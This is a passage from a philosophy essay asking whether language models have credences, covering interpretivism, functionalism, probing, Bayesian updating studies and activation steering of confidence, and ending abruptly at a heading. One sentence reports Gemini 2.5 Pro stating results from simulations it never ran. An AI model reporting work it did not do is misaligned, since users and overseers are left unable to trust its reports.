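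In 2025 the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied a version of this view to ChatGPT. On their definition, which Smolin and Wilder quote, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well". The definition requires less information than Lewis's, because we can test predictions without knowing all the physical facts. As worded, it assumes that the agent is rational and tolerates some failed predictions, whereas Lewis's "more or less" would also allow us to attribute somewhat irrational beliefs.

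### Disagreement, ties and incoherence

Eriksson and Hájek object that interpreters may disagree. If one interpreter assigns Karl a credence of .7 in rain and another assigns him .5, it isn't clear whose opinion counts.

The facts and Lewis's principles may not determine Karl's credence independently of who interprets him, because the principle of charity refers to what Karl ought to believe in *our* opinion, and people can differ about that. Suppose Karl has seen a bent coin land heads 7 times in 10. One interpreter thinks he should expect heads with a probability of .70, the observed frequency. Another follows Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, and gets 8/12, or about .67. If Karl's behaviour fits both numbers, the two interpreters, both applying charity, will assign him different credences. The difference hardly matters here, and we can say his credence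 is about .7. Interpreters with very different standards of evidence would be a more serious problem, though Karl's choices would often rule out one of their answers.

Eriksson and Hájek also object that several imperfect interpretations may fit a person's behaviour equally well. Suppose Karl says that rain is 70 per cent likely but bets as if it were 50 per cent likely. We could give him a credence of .7 and regard his bets as timid, or a credence of .5 and regard his words as exaggerated. Lewis accepts that such ties can leave the facts indeterminate, as they may with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. Karl's credence would then lie somewhere between .5 and .7, with no exact value. This is acceptable, since few people think that Clara's credence in rain is exactly .7 rather than .701. But a researcher who finds such conflicts in a language model should report a range of credences.

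Lewis refuses to accept a tie between two *perfect* interpretations. He writes that a proof that such a tie is possible would show only that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. This is only a credo, as he calls it himself. The American philosopher W. V. Quine drew the opposite lesson from indeterminacy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, his thesis is that there can never be a single correct way of determining what someone means and believes.

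The last objection is that incoherent credences seem impossible to attribute. If an interpreter has to interpret Sophia as rational, she can't have a credence of .52 in sun and .60 in no sun, however muddled she is. Probabilism would then be true by definition, because anyone with credences would have coherent ones.

Lewis can reply that his principles hold only for the most part. Suppose Sophia would pay 52 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is sunny, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it isn't. Credences of .52 and .60 would explain these prices, but they add up to more than 1, and no coherent pair explains both prices. An interpreter could therefore attribute the incoherent pair because it makes better sense of what she does. This is a good reply for mild cases. But Lewis also requires the attributed attitudes to be coherent enough for us to compare the expected utilities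 of her options, and he doesn't specify how much incoherence an interpreter should accept to explain one more choice. Goldstein and Lederman's definition has more difficulty here because it assumes a rational agent. It would probably give Sophia a coherent pair such as .46 and .54 and treat her prices as errors.

### A machine with stored replies

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that behaves sensibly without thinking. Its makers have written down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line.

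Suppose the machine's makers wrote all its lines about tomorrow's weather as Clara would have written them. The machine recommends umbrellas and agrees to buy tickets on rain for up to 70 cents. A credence of .7 in rain predicts all its replies, but the machine never estimates anything. The opinion seems to belong to the makers, just as the forecast Sophia reads aloud belongs to the newspaper.

Some interpretivists have to accept that the machine has the credence. Donald Davidson, whom *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes, held that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to learn about a speaker's beliefs, and he allowed only behaviour as evidence. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) contrasts such behaviourist programmes with Lewis's, which he calls physical interpretation because it works out a person's attitudes from physical facts. He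 adds that internal mechanisms can play a part in it.

Lewis can therefore deny that the machine has the credence, although rationalization and charity alone don't give him a reason to. Both principles concern how well the attributed attitudes fit behaviour and evidence, and the machine's behaviour is impeccable. But Lewis also expects beliefs to be related to one another in the normal way. Clara's single opinion about rain combines with her other opinions to produce many different actions. The machine has a separate entry for every conversation, and changing one would leave the others unchanged. This answer seems right, but it makes credence depend on how the behaviour is produced as well as on the behaviour itself.

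Block's example gives little reason to think that language models work by looking up replies. Even if users had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, 20 turns would allow 10⁶⁰ different conversations, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth. A model with 7 billion weights fits on a memory stick. It may have memorised the answers to common questions, but it must compute most of its replies. Sensible behaviour across many new cases is therefore some evidence about how a real model works, though it wouldn't be evidence about how a machine of unlimited size works. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) examines both the internal representations of language models and their dispositions to act.

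### One number behind sixteen replies

Smolin and Wilder have carried out the most direct test of whether credences predict what models do. They start from Goldstein and Lederman's definition, but set aside whether it is the right account of belief. Their nine models range from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and they gave each of them 500 cases in three domains:

- In the medical domain, the model read a patient's age, blood pressure history and other details. The unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
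- In the social domain, the model read part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. The unknown was whether a particular player was one.
- In the scientific domain, the model read two versions of a survey experiment. The unknown was whether the first version would produce a higher average response.

For each case, they collected 16 replies. Three were assessments of probability: a number, a choice among five ranges, and a choice among five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 were decisions under specific instructions. In four of these, they told the model to act if the probability was above a certain threshold. In another four, they specified how bad the two mistakes were relative to each other, and in the remaining four, they offered a bet.

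The instructions came in matching sets. If a bet wins r points when the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise, it has a positive expected value when

p × r − (1 − p) > 0, which means p > 1/(r + 1)

A bet that wins 9 points is therefore worth accepting when p is above 10 per cent. Someone who screens patients above a 10 per cent threshold should act at the same point, as should someone who regards a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless test. The researchers used r values of 2, 4, 9 and 19, which correspond to thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

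They then looked for one number per case, z, that would explain all 16 replies. Without restrictions, this would be too easy. Thirteen yes-or-no decisions can form only 8,192 patterns, so a number with four decimal places could serve as a code for the whole pattern without resembling a credence at all. Smolin and Wilder therefore required z to work as a credence should. A higher z had to make each positive decision more likely. The probabilities that the model stated had to average out at z. And once z was fixed, the replies had to be independent of one another, so that no second factor linked them. For decisions, their formula is equivalent to

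odds of acting = (odds(z) / odds(t))^b

where odds(z) is z/(1 − z), t is the value of z at which the model acts half the time, and b measures how sharply its choices respond. Suppose t is .10 and z is .20. The odds are then 1/9 and 1/4, and their ratio is 2.25. If b is 1, the model acts about 69 per cent of the time. If b is 2, it acts about 84 per cent of the time, and if b is 10, almost always. The researchers estimated t and b separately for each decision. A model that ignored a stated threshold of 10 per cent and consistently acted above 20 per cent could therefore still count as coherent.

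They fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others. In one test, they inferred z from the three probability assessments and predicted the 13 decisions. In another, they inferred z from the decisions and predicted the assessments. The score was how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Highly capable models scored between .8 and .95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their replies. Weaker models scored much lower. Their choices shifted in the right direction as z rose, but weakly and noisily.

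Giving each case two numbers instead of one barely changed the predictions, and neither did replacing the formula with a more flexible curve. For the strongest models, z also captured nearly all the information about the truth that the decisions contained. Yamin and colleagues found that stated probabilities in their medical cases missed some of the information in the decisions, but they used different models and data.

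Smolin and Wilder also tested whether the predictions carried over to new situations. They replaced the separately fitted thresholds with those implied by the instructions, then fitted the formula on two kinds of instruction and predicted the third. They did the same with domains, and finally changed both at once. For the best models, the ordering score stayed close to 1 and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. Accuracy fell considerably for weaker models. This success in new situations is better evidence for credences than the first result, because a number that represents how likely something is should help an observer predict a kind of decision they haven't seen before.

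Stated confidence also predicted behaviour well. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive performance that all the other replies gave. The figure was significantly lower for weak models. But every prompt asked the model to write out its reasoning first. A model told to screen when the probability is above 10 per cent could write down an estimate, compare it with 10 per cent and choose accordingly. A stated probability would predict a decision made that way, but it might predict much less well when a model acts without first writing down an estimate.

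The experiment has other limits. All the questions had two possible answers, and the decisions were single choices rather than parts of a longer plan. The specified thresholds never exceeded one third, so the study shows little about how models act when they should require near-certainty. The researchers kept only the cases in which all 16 replies were readable, which removed 37 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. Since z concerns a single proposition in each case, the test can't show whether a model's credences in different propositions cohere.

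### Would a risk calculator pass?

A program could calculate a patient's risk of kidney disease from age, blood pressure history and other details, using a formula that a statistician fitted to medical records. A second part of the program could read the 16 prompts and follow the instructions. If the program calculates a risk of .12, it reports 12 per cent, chooses the matching range and calls the disease "very unlikely". It screens at thresholds of 5 and 10 per cent but not at 20. It accepts a bet that wins 9 points or loses 1, which has an expected gain of .12 × 9 − .88, or .20 points, and declines one that wins 4 points or loses 1, which has an expected loss of .40.

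This program would pass the test better than any language model. One number determines all its replies, and it follows every instruction exactly. Its performance doesn't change with the wording, so predictions would also carry over from one kind of instruction to another. It couldn't play Werewolf, but we could add two more calculators and a switch to select among them.

Some interpretivists would accept that the program has a credence. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress that interpretivism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, and doesn't require consciousness or intelligence. On this view, a language model that passes also has credences, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the program has one too.

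Another answer is that an interpretation must predict better than any equally simple alternative. The calculator's formula describes it completely, so attributing a credence to it adds nothing. Nobody has a comparably short description of a large language model, so attributing credences to one is useful. But this answer makes credences depend on our ignorance. Clara would still have opinions about the weather even if someone discovered a short formula for her reactions to it.

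Lewis's principles suggest a better way to distinguish the two systems. Suppose we add to the patient's profile that a new blood test shows normal kidney function. Clara would lower her credence, as the principle of charity would lead us to expect. The calculator's formula has no input for the test, so its estimate would stay at .12. A language model can read the new sentence and may well revise its estimate, but the main experiment didn't test this because it never changed the evidence about a case. The rationalization principle requires desires as well as beliefs. Twelve of the 13 decision prompts supplied the goal, so a system could do well on them by following instructions, even if it wanted nothing. The plain decision leaves the threshold to the model, and a stable threshold there would be some sign of a preference, for instance about missed diagnoses and needless tests.

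The test is therefore much better at ruling out credences than at establishing them. If no single number predicts a model's replies, as with the weakest models, it is hard to argue that the model has a definite credence. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief.

### Weights, conversations and personas

If a language model has credences, it is unclear what has them. One candidate is the model's weights, which are the same for every user. Another is a single conversation, in which the weights operate on a particular text. A third is a persona, such as the helpful assistant or a character a user has asked the model to play. Dung and Thormann (2026), who examine explanations of deceptive behaviour as role-play, explicitly leave open which kind of thing has a model's mental states.

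Each of the 16 prompts in the main experiment presented the case afresh, so the model reasoned about it separately each time. The number z summarised these 16 lines of reasoning. If z was a credence at all, it belonged to the model's weights rather than to any one conversation.

Smolin and Wilder also ran an experiment that separates the two. For 30 cases from each domain, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five times about how likely the event was, without telling the models to commit to a number. After each piece of reasoning, they asked five times for a probability, which produced 750 answers per model and domain. They then calculated what share of the variation in answers to the same case came from the reasoning. The share would be 1 if answers differed only between pieces of reasoning, and 0 if the reasoning made no difference. It was typically about .5.

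They then sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and gave the model all 16 prompts after each. Replies after one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict replies after another piece about the same case, but predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both sets of replies followed the same piece. The model's opinion about a case therefore tends to be partly shared across conversations and partly formed within each one.

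When the model reasons about the earlier question of whether 1,003 is prime, it gives "prime" a probability of .01 in 70 runs out of 100 and .99 in the rest. The average is about .30, but attributing a credence of .30 to the weights interprets the model's behaviour poorly. Suppose we offer the model a ticket that pays a dollar if 1,003 is prime, and it reasons before deciding. An agent with a credence of .30 would buy the ticket at 20 cents and refuse it at 40. If the model acts on the probability it reaches in each run, it buys the ticket in about 30 per cent of runs, whether the price is 20, 40 or 80 cents. It makes more sense to attribute a credence near 0 to some conversations and a credence near 1 to the others.

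When reasoning changes the estimate only slightly, it is reasonable to attribute the credence to the weights. This probably applies to most versions of a familiar fact, such as who directed *Fight Club*, because training settles the answer before any conversation begins.

Lewis's later work offers some support for considering the weights even when we interpret a single conversation. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis admits that he had stated the problem too individualistically, and that it should concern Karl and others of his kind. When we interpret a conversation, other conversations with the same weights are a natural choice for the others of its kind. If one conversation contains only a few ambiguous replies, we could use the others to decide what those replies most likely express.

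Personas are harder to assess because the same behaviour can be interpreted in two ways. Suppose a user asks a model to play a man who believes the Earth is flat, and the model stays in character, even when offered imaginary bets. We could attribute a high credence in a flat Earth to the persona, or a low one to the model, together with the aim of playing its part well. Both interpretations predict the same replies as long as the model stays in character. They predict different replies if the user asks, in the same conversation, for help planning a real flight from Santiago to Sydney. If the model plans the route on the assumption that the Earth is round, the second interpretation is better.

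Smolin and Wilder mention personas but don't test them. With their method, a researcher could infer z from a model's replies in one persona and check how well it predicts the replies in another. If it predicted them nearly as well as it predicted other replies in the first persona, there would be little reason to give each persona its own credence.

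## Credence as an internal state with a causal role

Block's machine with stored replies and the program that calculates the risk of kidney disease both suggest that having a credence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. Functionalists build their account of the mind on this idea. They hold that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its functional role, the pattern of causes and effects that connects it to perception, other mental states and behaviour. On this view, Clara's credence of .7 in rain is whatever state inside her has the functional role of being fairly confident that it will rain.

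Part of a credence's causal role is to respond to evidence. When Clara hears a storm warning, her credence in rain goes up. Credences also combine with goals to produce choices, so Clara, who wants to stay dry, takes an umbrella. She draws inferences from her credences too, so as she becomes surer of rain, she becomes surer that the football match will be cancelled. Her credences also guide what she says, unless she has a reason to mislead someone.

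Ramsey took a similar view in 1926, when he called the degree of a belief "a causal property of it" and explained this roughly as how far we are prepared to act on the belief. He denied that degree of belief is a strength of feeling, because people feel almost nothing about what they take for granted. He also held that a belief doesn't have to be causing anything at the moment, just as arsenic is poisonous even if nobody eats it.

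Functionalism defines credence partly by its role in action, as Ramsey's remark does, but also counts its other roles. David Christensen argued in 2001 that credences explain other things besides preferences, so we shouldn't define them by their connection to preferences alone. For example, a nervous learner's confidence in his driving can calm him and help him pass his test.

A state's causal role isn't enough to assign it the number .7, but a functionalist can use Ramsey's or Savage's method to derive the number from Clara's preferences. The functionalist can then treat those preferences as a measure of the state rather than its definition.

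Functionalists must also allow for exceptions. A paralysed man can be sure it will rain without reaching for an umbrella, and a stubborn man may stay sure whatever he hears. Functionalists usually answer that a credence has to play its role normally, or for the most part. This suggests that some systems have states that are only partly like credences. The kidney program's estimate, for example, guides its choices but hardly responds to new evidence.

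The causal role does not require neurons. Keeling and Street point out that credences could exist in both brains and computers if a state counts as a credence because of the computation it takes part in. They add that one can accept this without accepting that a computer could be conscious.

### Four criteria for a belief-like state

If credences are internal states, it makes sense to look for them inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend this because a model can't collect winnings from a bet and may have no preferences, while researchers can read and alter all its activations. They also considered models' behaviour too limited to reveal stable beliefs, a reason that has weakened now that models run code and help to design experiments. They want to find an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or gives it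 a level of confidence, and that the model uses to work out what to write. They propose four criteria for such a tag, each a matter of degree.

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right about claims on which we would expect the model to be reliable. If the readings are credences, they should do well under a scoring rule such as the quadratic score. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to meet this criterion on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". Levinstein and Herrmann then added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the same as guessing.

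The accuracy criterion is closer to Davidson's principle of charity than to Lewis's, because it requires true beliefs rather than reasonable ones. A model trained on carefully selected falsehoods might have reasonable beliefs that are mostly false, and accuracy would then be the wrong test. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge such cases but prefer accuracy for ordinary models because truth is much easier to check than reasonableness.

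Coherence requires the readings to fit together, and to stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. For example, a probe should give the same reading for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues published a method that used a form of coherence to search for beliefs, but its readings proved unreliable when Levinstein and Herrmann rephrased sentences with negations. Coherence is also too easy to satisfy, since a state that tracked what would be true in a world just like ours but with two moons would give perfectly coherent readings.

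Uniformity requires one method of reading the state to work across different subjects. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found something like this for location in Llama-2 models, whose representations of place worked for both cities and landmarks. Truth seems less uniform. Samuel Marks and Tegmark looked for a direction in the activations (a fixed pattern of change across many of them) that separated true statements from false ones. In some cases, the direction was different for positive and negated statements about cities.

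The uniformity criterion concerns how we measure belief more than what belief is. Clara's brain might store her opinions about the weather and about her friends in quite different ways, and she would still have both. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require uniformity. They include it because a researcher who needed a new method for every subject couldn't discover what a model believed about an unfamiliar subject.

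The last criterion, use, is the closest to functionalism. The model has to use the state as a belief when it produces its output. Kenneth Li and colleagues provide a good example of a state in use, though not of a belief about truth in general. They trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, then used probes to read the contents of the squares from its activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When they edited the activations to represent a different board, the model's predictions of legal moves changed accordingly.

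Without the editing, the probes' success would have proved much less. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how a probe could succeed even if the model had no representation of the board. The activations might encode only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules and computed the position from the moves. The activations would then carry information about the board but fail the criterion of use.

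Testing whether a model uses a belief is harder than testing whether it uses the position of a piece, because what a belief leads to depends on the model's goals. Honest and deceptive models both do better with true beliefs, but they write different things. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest using cases where the goal is explicit. For example, a researcher could tell a model in a prompt that it is raining, that it wants to stay dry, and that it can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If altering the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" made it choose the newspaper, that would be evidence that the model uses the belief.

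### Whether credences are the best explanation

Keeling and Street ask whether credences are the best explanation of what models can do. They set aside models' reports of their own confidence, because a system trained to imitate human text might produce such reports without having credences. Their example is a model that moves around a simulated environment with commands such as "move left" and then describes the layout. One explanation is that it has degrees of confidence about where things are. If no other explanation were as good, we could infer that it has credences, as a doctor infers an infection from a patient's symptoms.

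They find this inference too quick, because the model may instead have learned statistical patterns in language that are sufficient for the task. They accept that probes can predict better than chance whether a sentence is true, but the probes may be detecting something other than beliefs. For example, if a model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth, a probe that detected those desires would also predict truth. Even a belief-like state might mark sentences only as true or false, with no degrees of confidence. They therefore call the evidence inconclusive.

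The desire interpretation is far-fetched for most facts, since it is hard to see why a model would want Paris rather than Lyon to be the capital of France. The point about degrees is more serious, and some of the research that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss bears on it directly. Adam Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, on symbols produced by a process with hidden states. An ideal observer would assign each hidden state a probability and update it after every symbol. The researchers could read these probabilities from the networks' activations, even when the possible probabilities formed a complicated fractal. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the activations as, in effect, the network's credences about the hidden state.

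Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and their colleagues added to the evidence about inference by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, turned a question into an answer. They found that it combined separately stored facts. Together with the Othello experiment, this makes it harder to explain everything models do by superficial patterns in text. But a credence has to play all of these roles, and the evidence for them comes from different systems. The graded states were in networks trained on artificial sequences, and nobody had shown that the states traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku carried degrees of confidence.

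### Responding to evidence

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time. For a functionalist this is a large omission, because responding to evidence is a central part of the role. The standard rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds. For two rival hypotheses A and B and some evidence E,

new odds of A against B = old odds × P(E given A) / P(E given B)

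Suppose Clara thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. She then sees dark clouds, which appear on 80 per cent of rainy mornings and 20 per cent of dry ones. The odds of rain rise from 1:1 to 4:1, so her credence in rain should rise from .50 to .80.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule on pre-trained models from five families. In one example, the text "My favourite author is" could continue with "William Shakespeare" or "Jane Austen". The researchers measured the odds of the two names with and without a preceding sentence in which the speaker says she prefers social observers. They also measured the probability of that sentence after each name, and used these probabilities to calculate how far the odds should have moved. They made 6,460 such comparisons in ten categories.

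The main measure was the correlation between the logarithms of the expected and actual changes in the odds. It was positive for every model and rose from .477 for the smallest version of GPT-2 to .743 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with almost 15 billion parameters. Larger models nearly always did better than smaller ones from the same family. But the models changed their odds too little. For the larger Qwen model, the slope of actual against expected changes was .482, while perfect updating would give 1. With that slope, the clouds would raise Clara's credence only to about .66. In 24 per cent of the comparisons, the model's odds moved in the wrong direction.

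Measurement error may explain some of the apparent caution. The expected change was itself estimated from token probabilities, and random error in that estimate would flatten the slope even if the model updated perfectly. It is also unclear what the probabilities represent, because they concern which author an imaginary speaker will name, which is close to a plain prediction of text. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not match the beliefs that would guide a model's actions. They also didn't test any post-trained models.

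Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, studied two post-trained models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. They asked questions about science, trivia and arithmetic, and supplied passages of different quality. With 200 science questions, GPT-4o gave these results on average:

| Passage supplied | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | .925 | .730 |
| Correct explanation | .986 | .915 |
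| About half of the correct explanation | .948 | .820 |
| Correct explanation with conflicting sentences added | .977 | .905 |
| Conflicting sentences only | .875 | .675 |
| Passage about a different science question | .861 | .700 |
| Right answer reached by guesswork or vague memory | .902 | .880 |

Good evidence made GPT-4o more confident, as it should. But an irrelevant passage lowered its confidence more than one that contradicted the right answer. GPT-3.5-turbo was even more sensitive to irrelevant passages, which lowered its stated confidence from .851 to .714. The models also gave too little weight to signs that an explanation was unreliable. An explanation based on guesswork tended to raise their token probabilities and sampling frequencies, though not their stated confidence.

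Kim and colleagues conclude that the models follow Bayesian principles for good evidence but not for irrelevant or conflicting evidence. The result for conflicting evidence is less clear, because they measured the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave. In one of their illustrations, a model that has read a misleading passage changes its answer from "mitochondria" to "chloroplasts" and states a confidence of .8. Its credence in "mitochondria" may have fallen a long way, as the evidence warranted, but the .8 doesn't measure that credence. A better test would ask for the model's confidence in the same proposition before and after it reads the passage.

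The irrelevant passages are also an imperfect test. If an examiner gave Clara a passage with a question, she might reasonably expect it to help, and doubt her own answer when it didn't seem to. Kim and colleagues found that a passage from a different field affected the models less than one from the same field. This fits the idea that the models, like Clara, were partly responding to how relevant the passage seemed.

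Neither study let the models reason at length or use tools. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that reasoning and tools made a large difference. In one task, 20 Questions, the model had to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The researchers asked it how likely each candidate animal was to produce each answer, and used these judgments to calculate what it should have concluded. In the other task, the model had to identify an invented protein by choosing experiments. The prompt gave it the initial probabilities and everything else it needed to apply Bayes' theorem. The researchers ran each task 40 times.

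None of the five open models updated accurately without reasoning. By the end of a task, the probability they assigned to the right answer was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own questions or experiments. On the protein task, the newer models often picked the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. When three of the models could reason first, their probabilities on the simpler protein task were almost exactly right. The best of them, Gemma 4 31B, also stayed mostly consistent in 20 Questions for up to ten questions.

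A harder version of the protein task had no exact formula for the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the method it needed, but with reasoning alone it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

Success on the protein task may show skill at calculation rather than credences that respond to evidence. A student can apply Bayes' theorem to an imaginary disease in an exam without forming an opinion about any real one. The game of 20 Questions tests something closer to ordinary opinion, because the model has to supply its own judgments about animals. In both tasks, the model reported its updated probabilities and also used them to choose what to ask or test next.

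When a language model reasons, part of the state that carries its estimate is text it has already written. A functionalist needn't object to this. If a doctor kept her running estimate of a diagnosis in her notes and consulted them before each decision, the notes would play part of the causal role of a credence.

### Altering the state

Suppose a probe gives a high reading whenever a model goes on to answer a question and a low one whenever it declines. The probe may have found the state that causes the choice, a side effect of a choice the model has already made, or a feature of the question that influences both the reading and the choice. Smolin and Wilder inferred their single number for each case from the model's replies, so it also doesn't show what caused those replies.

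Researchers can test what a state causes by changing it while keeping the question the same. In activation steering, they identify a pattern that distinguishes a model's activations on high-confidence questions from those on low-confidence ones. They then add or subtract this pattern while the model processes a new question.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports such an experiment on Gemma 3 27B, which could choose an answer or abstain. The model abstained on 66.5 per cent of questions under the strongest steering towards low confidence, and on 7.0 per cent under the strongest steering towards high confidence. The correlation between steering strength and the change in abstention was −.99.

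This is much better evidence of a causal role than a probe's reading, but the pattern might not represent confidence that an answer is correct. The researchers defined high confidence as a large difference between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. A pattern that increases this difference could instead encode a tendency not to abstain. Steering raised confidence in the answers and lowered confidence in abstaining, which the researchers take as a sign of a coherent mechanism. But if the probabilities of all the options sum to 1, raising the total probability of the answers necessarily lowers the probability of abstaining.

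A change in how often a model abstains isn't enough to show that an experimenter has altered a credence, because altering the tendency to abstain has the same result. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers changed how often the small model Qwen3-4B abstained by steering it along directions that represented abstaining itself. The size of the effect depended on which examples they had used to find the directions. Random directions had no effect, so the behaviour doesn't change with just any disturbance.

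*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), a study of Gemma 4 31B, separates the signals for stated confidence and correctness more carefully. It reports a representation linked to stated confidence that strongly predicted whether the model would later answer or abstain. This representation was almost at right angles to the one for correctness, so moving along one direction would hardly change the reading on the other. The researchers then removed the part of the stated-confidence direction that overlapped with a signal based on answer probabilities, and steered the model along what remained. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with.

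If that interpretation is right, the state that controls abstention in this model is more like resolve than credence. It affects what the model does but carries little of the information about whether an answer is true. Similarly, after two glasses of wine, a person may answer more quiz questions without becoming more confident of any particular answer.

These methods are also limited because a credence is always in some proposition, whereas this kind of steering applies the same pattern to every question. A more specific experiment would directly raise only a model's confidence that 1,003 is prime. The model should then pay more for a ticket that wins if 1,003 is prime, and it should also become more confident that 17 doesn't divide 1,003. If only its answer to the original question changed, the experimenters would have altered its reply but not its credence.

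Changing the model's goal would be another way to test whether the state combines with a goal as a credence does. Suppose a teacher asks a model to answer only the questions it is unsure about, so that she can see its mistakes, and to pass on the rest. Steering that raised the model's confidence should now make it pass more often instead of less, while steering that strengthened a tendency to answer should still make it pass less often. None of these three studies reports such a reversal.

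### Aiming at truth

Even a state that played the whole role might not be a belief, according to Hofweber and colleagues. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a pre-trained model has internal states that represent the world, but still deny that these are beliefs. Their argument has three premises:

1. A belief has truth as its standard of correctness. A false belief is defective simply because it is false.
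2. The standard of correctness for a model's internal states comes from the goal of its training.
3. The goal of pre-training is only to predict how text continues.

On this view, then, a purely pre-trained model has no states with truth as their standard, and so no beliefs. It can't have credences either, since a credence is the strength of a belief. This holds even for a model with a detailed picture of the world, because the standard for that picture is whether it helps the model predict text. A false but simple picture could meet that standard.

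They defend the first premise by comparing belief with imagination. If you aren't the head chef of a French restaurant, it is a mistake to believe that you are, but not to imagine it. A functionalist can explain this contrast without a standard of correctness. Someone who believes she is the head chef turns up at the restaurant and gives orders, while someone who imagines it stays at home. If these causal roles are enough to distinguish belief from imagination, a model's state could be a belief because of what it does, regardless of what it is supposed to do.

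The premise also needs adjusting before it applies to credences. Sophia's credence of .52 that it will be sunny is neither true nor false, and it isn't defective just because the day turns out cloudy. One could say instead that credences should be close to the truth, where the quadratic score measures closeness. This keeps the spirit of the premise but makes correctness a matter of degree.

The second premise of Hofweber and colleagues' argument is open to an objection based on evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants, not for believing truths. If the goal of the whole process set the standard for every state, the standard for human beliefs would be reproduction, and by the first premise they wouldn't count as beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein use the same comparison against the more general claim that a model trained to predict text can't track the truth,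 because a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal.

A defender could say that evolution gave some of our states the more specific job of tracking the truth, because that helped our ancestors survive. Many philosophers explain representation this way. In an example that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, toads have states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and natural selection favoured these states because they helped toads catch flies. But the same reasoning applies to pre-training, which keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors. If some weights reduce errors because they track which city is the capital of France, tracking this fact is part of their job.

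What is true about France and what people write about France coincide almost everywhere in the training text, so it is unclear which of them the state is supposed to track. Where the two differ, as with a popular myth, pre-training rewards a model for predicting the myth. This is the best remaining reason to accept Hofweber and colleagues' conclusion. Yet a model that has to continue both astronomy textbooks and flat-earth forums might predict both better if it represented the actual shape of the Earth separately from each writer's opinion. Probes and steering could help test whether pre-trained models do this.

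The second premise also has an odd consequence. Hofweber and colleagues say that a model trained on text that developers selected for its truth might have beliefs, while one trained on text that merely happened to be true would not. Suppose two companies train models on the same true sentences in the same order and end up with identical weights, but only one company chose the sentences because they were true. On this view, only that company's model might have beliefs. Yet the two models would respond to every prompt with the same probabilities, so the difference in origin couldn't help to explain anything either model did. A defender might compare them to a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery, which also differ only in their origin, but we attribute credences partly to explain behaviour.

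The third premise is true of pre-training in its simplest form, but developers don't use text indiscriminately. Kim and colleagues note that training sets come mainly from books and filtered web pages, which expose models mostly to well-justified information. Filtering for quality favours reliable sources over nonsense, but that isn't the same as selecting for truth. How far the premise applies to a given model therefore depends on what its developers were filtering for.

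Most people use post-trained models, which Hofweber and colleagues think may well have beliefs if the training rewarded truthfulness. They have some doubt about this, because human raters reward what they believe is true, and raters can be wrong. But if the approval of fallible raters is close enough to truth to give a model's states the aim of being true, it is unclear why pretraining text, which fallible authors wrote and developers filtered for quality, would not be close enough too.

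## Credence as a basic notion that cannot be defined

Eriksson and Hájek examined the accounts of de Finetti, Jeffrey, Ramsey and Lewis, found fault with each, and concluded that we should treat credence as a basic notion, a view philosophers call primitivism. Primitivists accept that Clara has a credence of .7 in rain and that it helps explain why she takes an umbrella. But they think we can't define that credence in terms of bets, preferences or anything else that isn't already a degree of belief.

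### The monk who wants nothing

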